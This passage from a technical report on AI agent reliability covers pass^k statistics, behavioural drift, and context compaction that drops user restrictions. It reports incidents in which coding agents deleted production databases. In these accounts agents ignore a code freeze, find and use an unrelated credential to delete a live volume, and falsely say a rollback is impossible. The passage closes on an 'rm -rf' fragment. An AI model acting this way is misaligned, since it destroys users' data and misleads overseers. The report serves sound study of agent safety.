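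Khurana calls a question deterministic if its outcome was the same in all three runs. By this definition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was deterministic on 93% of the questions. Three runs are too few to establish determinism, since an agent that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right three times in a row. All 100 questions needed only `SELECT` queries, so wrong answers did not damage the data. The results show that an agent's choice of query varies, but they don't measure how often it would choose a different `DELETE` statement for the same task.

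*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also reports that changes on individual tasks cancelled out, so the average score barely moved across repeats of a 50-task set. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. The share of tasks that varied for the model Sonnet also differed between series of repeats, from 25.3% in one to 46.0% in a second that used a subset of the same tasks.

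### pass^k and the models of 2026

*pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then:

pass^k = p^k
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. A benchmark averages these probabilities over its tasks.

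An agent's true success rate on a task, p, is unknown, so researchers estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed, from recorded runs. Bjarnason and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the estimate is 126/252, or 50%.

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and discard the bad ones, as a programmer can with code and a set of tests. An agent with write access to a production database has no such luxury, because a bad attempt has already changed the data. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the success rate on single attempts was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. A reader who saw only the middle figure would think this agent more than three times as dependable as it is.

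Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^20 of 50% and the second has a pass^20 of about one in a million.

Li and colleagues found real differences of this kind among models from 2026. They ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times with 18 models, five of which appear here.

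| Model | Single runs that passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed in every run and more than twice as many that it failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but is far more repeatable. For work on a live database, an operator may well prefer Astra, because a few rehearsals on staging would reveal most of the tasks it cannot do. With Kimi-K3, the outcome of 80% of the tasks changed from run to run, so a successful rehearsal would be much weaker evidence that the agent would succeed in production.

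Some of this variation may come from the language model that plays the user in these tasks. Only its opening request is fixed, so its later replies can differ between runs. In an audit of 19,390 such replies, two judge models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory statements. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged replies and confirmed only about half.

The best models appear more consistent on a benchmark without a simulated user. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each, at temperature 1.0, on 467 tasks that involve calls to web services. For the leading models, the share of tasks passed in all five runs (pass^5) was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average for single runs. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. Across all the models, pass^5 varied by 44 points, while the share of tasks passed in at least one of the five runs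 (pass@5) varied by only 7. Passing all five runs is easier than passing all 20, so the two benchmarks do not contradict each other, but an operator cannot apply either benchmark's figures to a different job.

It is still unclear whether agents are becoming more consistent as they become more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its measure of reliability includes robustness and well-calibrated confidence as well as consistency. The results came out in February, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the figures for those two models suggest that consistency, at least, has since improved.

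### Differences that nothing downstream depends on

Not every difference between two runs matters. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call two results *process-equivalent* if they agree on every property that later steps use. They write this with a projection π, a function that keeps those properties of a result and discards the rest:

y ≡ y′ if and only if π(y) = π(y′)

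In one example, a coding agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment service. Two runs structure the code differently, but both versions pass the same tests, leave the service's interface unchanged and add no dependencies. If π keeps only properties like these, the two versions are process-equivalent.

Everything depends on what π keeps. Consider two queries that an agent might send before it removes the duplicate customers:

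`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id BETWEEN 90001 AND 90400;`

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id BETWEEN 90001 AND 90400 FOR UPDATE;`

The plain query and the one with `FOR UPDATE` return the same 400 rows if nobody else is changing the table. In PostgreSQL, the plain query takes a weak lock on the table, which blocks little except structural changes such as dropping it. The `FOR UPDATE` query takes a different table lock and also locks the 400 rows. Any other program that tries to change one of those rows has to wait until the agent's transaction (a group of commands the database treats as a unit) ends. If the harness keeps the transaction open while the model generates its next step, the wait could last many seconds.

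The two queries are process-equivalent if π keeps only the returned rows, but not if it also keeps the locks. Ignoring the locks is reasonable on a staging server that nobody else is using. In production, those keys belong to real customers, and a customer who tries to change an address may have to wait for the agent. Whether the two queries are equivalent can therefore depend on the server.

The run that dropped and reloaded the table left the same customers in staging as the run that deleted by key, but it also removed the audit trigger. A comparison of only the rows would treat the two runs as equal.

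Mandl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their requirement does not specify whether the payment service should accept account numbers in lower case, so one version may accept them and another reject them, and both would pass the exit check that decides whether to adopt a result. They also insist on fixing π before the run, so nobody can decide which differences matter after seeing them. This is sensible, but it means that someone has to think of locks and triggers in advance. Engineers can use the definition to state precisely which differences matter to them, but it does not help them find any they have overlooked.

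### The arithmetic of rare failures

A conventional software test that passes once will usually pass again until someone changes the program. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with no change at all. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the agent will pass again. Operators want to know the failure rate, and the failures that matter most may be very rare.

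Suppose an agent uses a production credential it shouldn't in 1 run out of 10,000. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each task independently has a 0.0001 probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure in 15,000 tasks is 1 − 0.9999^15,000, or about 78%. The expected number of failures is 1.5. A company that runs 500 agent tasks a day would reach 15,000 in a month.

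Testing is unlikely to reveal a failure this rare. In 300 test runs, there is a 97% chance of seeing none. To find what 300 clean runs do establish, set the chance of seeing no failures to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If an agent completes about 300 test runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives this upper bound approximately. But a rate just under 1% would still produce nearly 150 failures in 15,000 runs. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 test runs without a failure.

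Average scores are barely affected by rare destructive actions. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency for a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. If 99 runs out of 100 succeed and one deletes real customer records, the score is 0.96. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because its outcome never varies. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. pass^k has a related weakness, because it counts a run that stops and asks for help the same as one that empties a table.

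All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent and have the same failure rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) includes independence between attempts in its definition of pass@k. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt so that one run cannot affect the next. In production, runs share a database, and damage from one run can mislead the agent in another. The 1% bound does not apply to 300 runs of a fully deterministic agent from the same starting point, because they all repeat the same test.

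Failures can also share a cause. Suppose the agent looks for another credential only when the staging login server is down, which happens on 1 day in 100, and that 1 run in 100 on such a day uses the production credential. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. But if the company spreads its 15,000 runs evenly over 100 days, the chance of at least one failure falls from 78% to about 54%. The expected number of failures is still 1.5, because failures tend to cluster on the same day. An engineer who ran 300 tests on a day when the server was up would find no failures.

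The outcomes of steps within a single run can also depend on each other. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's success rate on single steps would predict a pass rate of about 35% on a 20-step task if it failed independently at each step, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Some of the difference arises because the long tasks do not recheck every intermediate step, but Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early steps of a task tends to handle the later ones. An operator who multiplies the success rates of individual commands may therefore greatly underestimate how often the whole task succeeds.

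A shared cause is easier to test for once someone has identified it. In the login server example, the engineer can deliberately shut the server down and run the 300 tests while it is down. If none of them fails, the failure rate during an outage is below about 1%. Since outages happen on 1 day in 100, the overall failure rate from this cause is below about 1 in 10,000, a bound that would otherwise take 30,000 tests to establish. This covers only failures that follow a login outage, so the engineer would have to repeat the process for every other condition that might make the agent search for a credential.

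## Drift in a deployed system's behaviour

A failure rate measured in March is useful in June only if the agent still behaves as it did in March. We define the agent's behaviour at date t as P_t(a | x), the probability that it takes action a when it receives request x. The agent has drifted if the probabilities for the same request change and stay changed.

A change in the agent's commands counts as drift only if the request is the same in both periods. If engineers begin to ask for more table redesigns, the logs will contain more `DROP TABLE` commands, but the agent hasn't drifted. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, treating two services as equivalent only if they have the same distribution of responses to every prompt. Almost any software update could break that equivalence, but an operator mostly cares about changes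 that affect the commands.

One odd run is no evidence of drift. In the duplicate-rows example, the agent dropped and reloaded the table in 9 of 100 runs in March. If an engineer sees it do so once in June, the agent may well be unchanged, since at the March rate it has an 85% chance of doing this at least once in 20 runs. Even an action that never appeared in the March test proves little, because 100 runs without it are still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. A single use of the production credential is a good reason to investigate that run, but it doesn't show that the agent has changed.

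### Telling drift from chance

The engineer has to compare batches of runs. In the invented figures for March and June, deletions by key fell by 30 percentage points, about five times the standard error of roughly 6 points. Uses of the production credential rose from 1 run to 3, a difference of only about one standard error.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counts a drift as detectable if a test at the usual 5% significance level would find it 80% of the time. The true difference then has to be 2.8 standard errors. Since 2.8² is 7.84, the number of runs needed at each date is about:

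n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the old rate and q the new one. The last row of this table is Kaplan's own example.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed at each date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 760 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,000 |

Detecting a change in how often an agent causes a rare disaster takes many more observations than detecting a change in a common habit, even if the disaster rate triples.

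The formula assumes that two batches from an unchanged system differ only by chance. Kaplan checked this with a null test, in which the same model answers the same questions twice. The questions covered matters such as whether the model would accept being stopped. Across 40 versions of two small open-weight models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on one set of questions. This is the noise floor, so a smaller difference between March and June would not be evidence of drift. Moving an unmodified model to another server also shifted its score by up to about 3 points. With a few hundred replies per model, the smallest detectable drift was between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and its settings.

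Rewording one question many times gives less information than asking new questions, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this agreement multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Similarly, 100 runs of one database task give little information about other tasks.

Kaplan induced drift by fine-tuning the models on bad medical advice and tested them in chat, so the figures don't apply to agents that send SQL, but the procedure does. An engineer can run the March test on two different days in March and count a later change as drift only if it exceeds the difference between those two results.

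### What can change

An agent's behaviour can drift for at least five reasons, and the operator controls only some of them.

| What changes | Who changes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model behind a name | The provider | The name now leads to a newer model |
| The serving software or precision | The provider | New chips, new kernels, a routing fault |
| The harness | The agent's vendor or the operator | A new default setting or system prompt |
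| The agent's context and memory | The harness, during use | A summary omits an instruction |
| The database and its schema | Colleagues and other programs | A deletion now triggers further deletions |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) divides the provider's changes into two kinds. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers that model, for example through its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it documented the replacement. Without such a notice, a customer can't tell from the outputs which kind of drift has occurred.

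Changes to the database fit neither category, and the agent may be the same as before. Suppose that in May a colleague adds a rule to staging, `ON DELETE CASCADE`, which makes the database delete a customer's orders along with the customer. In June the agent sends the same `DELETE` statement as in March, but this time test orders disappear too. The engineer would find no difference by comparing commands, so they have to compare the database's contents as well.

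### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known early study of drift. They gave each version 50 easy programming problems, asked for "the code only", and sent the output straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%.

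Much of that fall was due to formatting. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code but which make the program invalid. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, objected that this counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure, and that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. The study's later version also tested the code with the extra text removed, and by that measure GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%. Still, a program that passed GPT-4's output directly to a database would have broken in June, even if the SQL itself was good.

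The critique also disputed a reported collapse in the ability to recognise prime numbers. The first version of the study had tested only primes, and the critics found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". After adding composite numbers, Chen and colleagues still reported a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results probably differ because the critics used only composites without small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even.

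Chen and colleagues also made an early measurement of the noise floor by putting the same opinion questions twice to the same version of GPT-3.5. The two answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed.

Later papers disagree about whether Chen and colleagues tested one model or two. Chen and colleagues say they compared two dated snapshots, so Chauvin and colleagues are right that the versions were explicitly different. Facchini describes them as the same model, which OpenAI had updated without disclosing when or how. Customers experienced drift if their model name moved from one snapshot to the other, but not if they kept using the March snapshot.

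### Watching a served model from outside

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can check for changes by repeatedly sending the same prompt. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request a single token in return. Some services also return the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the returned token alone. These log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier, so a difference between two readings does not by itself indicate a change.

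The method therefore takes N readings in each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the average distance between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and a(i) and b(i) are the averages for token i in the earlier and later periods. A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than expected by chance. The software pools all 2N readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. If nothing changed, it shouldn't matter which readings came earlier, so the real S should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

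For example, suppose the readings for one token were −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 before and −1.3, −1.4 and −1.5 after. The averages are −1.0 and −1.4, so S is 0.4. There are 20 ways to divide six readings into an earlier and a later group of three, and only two of them (the real one and its mirror image) give an S that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high for a firm conclusion. With ten readings per period there are 184,756 divisions, so much smaller p-values are possible.

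In laboratory tests on five small open-weight models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

For live services, Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter alarm instead of the p-value. Every hour they compared two adjacent sets of 24 readings. They recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When S is 1.0, a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the alarm did not detect small changes.

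Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, although OpenAI's GPT-4o did change on Microsoft's Azure service. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

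New weights, lower precision, different chips and an edited system prompt can all trigger an alarm, so an alarm alone doesn't identify the cause. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text. The method also can't show whether an agent's actions changed, since a shift in the reply to "x" may not affect whether the agent retries a login or searches for another credential. It can't detect changes in the customer's own harness. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied.

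Facchini measured decisions directly, which takes many more requests. Facchini asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a fictional startup, 5,400 times in September 2025 and again a year later. The prompts were byte-identical in both years, and within each year only the founder's details varied. In 2025 the model invested 0.30 standard deviations more in founders with French names than in founders with White American names. In 2026 that preference was gone. Tested together, nine such preferences had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but none passed the strictest test individually. A repeat after five weeks, used as the noise floor, showed no detectable change.

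This is fairly good evidence that a service can return different decisions a year later, even under a name meant to denote one fixed model. Chauvin and colleagues recorded no alarms on OpenAI's endpoints, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because they monitored those endpoints only in 2025 and used an insensitive alarm. Facchini can't tell what changed, and has no record of which model the service reported using in 2025.

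The same study shows that instability can easily be mistaken for drift. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for founders from elite universities halved in five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations. But it had risen by almost as much, from 0.27 to 0.42, between the first and second halves of one run in September. Facchini therefore does not count the later fall as drift.

### Two episodes at Anthropic

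Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure faults in August and September 2025, all of them version drift in Facchini's terms. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, 16% in the worst hour. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to give high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. At about the same time, new sampling code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the server discard the most probable token.

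Early reports from users were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, partly because so few requests were affected. Suppose, with invented rates, that an ordinary request fails 10% of the time and a misrouted one 40%. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.24%, and by the formula above an operator needs about 250,000 requests each from before and after the rise to detect it. When 16% are misrouted, the failure rate is 14.8% and about 740 requests from each period are enough.

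The faults also caused serious trouble for some users and none for others, because a user who reached the wrong server tended to return to it. The compiler bug depended on batch size and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, as it can with ordinary non-determinism. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

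The second episode was in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
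| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 in a final answer | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic's API was unaffected, so operators who called the same models from their own harness had none of these problems. Not every change was silent, since a notice inside the product explained the lower reasoning effort.

Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. In late March, two of them could affect someone who resumed an idle session, while neither affected someone who had raised the effort setting and worked without a break. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments then hid it from Anthropic's engineers, who took over a week to find the cause. They measured the brevity instruction's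 harm only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

A change in reasoning effort can affect a model's safety as well as the quality of its work. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned first, it gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 points less often. This is a reason to test an agent at the reasoning setting it will use in deployment. It is not evidence that medium effort made Claude Code less safe, because the model was artificially damaged and switching reasoning off is a more extreme change.

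### Instructions lost in long sessions

An agent can also drift within a single session, without any update. When a harness condenses a long conversation into a summary (*compaction*), the summary may keep the goal and progress but omit a restriction the user gave hours earlier.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated inbox to test whether an agent still followed a restriction after compaction. The researchers asked an agent based on an open-weight model to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until they said so. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on, without approving any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. The compaction summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, and in 28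 of the 75 where the restriction was lost. Repeating the restriction right after compaction reduced the total from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions on average, though they tested mostly small or older models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4) long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. The loss accumulates because each summary is based on the previous one, so a missing rule rarely comes back. The models differed widely, from 0.51 rules missing per summary for Opus to 2.73 for Codex, although all three had instructions from the harness to preserve constraints.

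Losses were smaller in real sessions. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction in 44 recorded coding sessions. But compaction lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files on disk, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the production tables" if that instruction existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues did not show that these losses caused misconduct, and in their runs, cheating began before the first compaction.

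One prominent report describes such a loss in real use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, deleted emails she had told it only to review. Goldman (2026) reported that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and wasn't sure she had found them all. Her explanation is therefore plausible but not independently confirmed. Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on the incident and showed that compaction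 can make an agent lose an instruction in this way.

Memory that persists between sessions can add to drift. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which software that condensed stored notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In other tests, agents whose memory only accumulated notes did worse than agents with no memory once the facts had reversed. For example, a note that keys 90001 to 90400 are duplicates would become dangerous once real customers received those keys.

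### Drift and destructive commands

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the closest measured link between drift and database damage. It studied compaction in seven models with simulated tools. The agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless tasks, and then gets a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule when the full conversation was available, but after compaction, models did so in 30% of runs. In a separate check on one model, the model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

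Violations of the rule against dropping a production table rose by 14 points. But each task had only 21 runs per condition, so this is a rise from no runs to 3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in four. The evidence is stronger for rules specific to one organisation. Violations of a rule to run database commands only in a certain region rose by 33 points, or 7 runs. Violations did not increase when the agent was asked to disable audit logging. Chen suggests that models refuse some destructive requests because of their training, whether or not they still have the rule. The compaction was deliberately aggressive, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

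Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which many harnesses preserve, but it raised them by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. In the duplicate-rows example, the line "Do not change production data" is in the system prompt, so it would probably survive compaction, though it might not if it had been typed into the conversation.

Evidence linking drift from provider-side changes to destructive actions is missing. Chauvin and colleagues recorded one token per request, and Facchini recorded investment decisions. Anthropic's two reports concern the quality of answers and code, and neither covers whether agents deleted more data or used more credentials without permission during the faults. To find out, someone would have to run the same agent on a disposable database before and after a known update. If the update raised the use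 of a forbidden credential from 1% of runs to 3%, the test would need about 760 runs before the update and 760 after to detect the increase reliably.

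## Unauthorised and unintended changes, and what caused them

Most evidence about destructive actions comes from accidents, because controlled experiments provide little. In 2025 and 2026, companies and individual developers reported several accidents in which an agent deleted live data or infrastructure while doing ordinary work.

A change is *unauthorised* if it falls outside what the user asked for or allowed. It is *unintended* if it has an effect that nobody wanted. Authorisation concerns the action and intention concerns the effect, so either problem can occur without the other. The duplicate-rows example can illustrate all four combinations:

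| | Effect the engineer wanted | Effect nobody wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised | The agent deletes the 400 duplicates from staging | The agent deletes the duplicates, and a forgotten cascade rule removes test orders too |
| Unauthorised | The agent finds a colleague's staging password in a file, logs in with it and deletes the right 400 rows | The agent uses the production credential and deletes 400 real customers |

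An engineer who checks only the contents of the database would not notice the borrowed password. That run still deserves attention because the next password the agent finds may give it access to something more valuable. The lost test orders are a different problem, since the agent did exactly what the engineer asked.

### Deletions that nobody authorised

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software-company community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

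Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. Standing instructions in a file also barred the agent from making changes without explicit permission. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which quotes Lemkin's screenshots. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code. Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, so the agent needed no special credential to reach the live records.

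The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he could, and he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin later described the app as a demo, though it held real data and he lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

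The order of events is uncertain. According to the agent, the database already appeared empty when it ran the command, so something else may have emptied it first. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. However, Masad confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune that the agent had deleted production data.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every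 other operation on the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent used the token to send one request, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the storage volume holding the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms could no longer find in their records. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

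Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* both date the deletion to 24 April, which is consistent with Crane's post. Reports conflict on whether the company recovered all its data.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions only "a more recent backup", which might leave a small gap. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats three months of records as permanently lost, and Techzine reports an incomplete recovery. These accounts match what Crane wrote before the recovery, so they are probably out of date.

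Crane and Railway also disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane says Railway offered no way to do this. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane did accept one mistake, keeping a production key on the company's computer.

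### Authorised work with an unintended result

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and run it on the same infrastructure as his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*).

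The accident turned on Terraform's *state file*, its record of the real objects it manages:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create a second copy.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
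4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it.

With the old state file in place, the command deleted the live database, the network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

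Grigorev had authorised the command but not its effect, and he writes that the incident was his fault. Fortune (2026) attributes the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* blames improper supervision. Both explanations fit his account, but neither mentions that the agent swapped the state files.

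On 28 July 2026, a developer had Claude Opus 5 rework some pages of a personal website (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, in Russian). The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command may need a *shadow database*, a scratch copy in which it replays the saved migrations. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow database.

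Prisma explains that its tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation, because a shadow database is meant to be wiped. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the saved migrations were out of date and did not include them. The agent stopped a few minutes later and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. One write-up listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to early August, but Antipov had already reported it on 30 July.

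The developer had given the agent very broad permission to run commands against the live database and fix its structure. This was one such command, but whether it was authorised depends on how one reads that permission. Wiping the site was clearly unintended, because no sensible reading of the request includes it.

Slips in a command's text can do the same damage on a personal computer. Willison (2025) records a case in which Claude Code meant to delete three project folders but added `~/`, the user's home directory, to the list. A worse case reportedly hit the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, on 19 July 2026. The only detailed account among these sources is The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a personal blog post about a bug report by the director of the society's inscriptions project. The director had asked Claude Code to clear a cache, and its command included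 this fragment:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*"`

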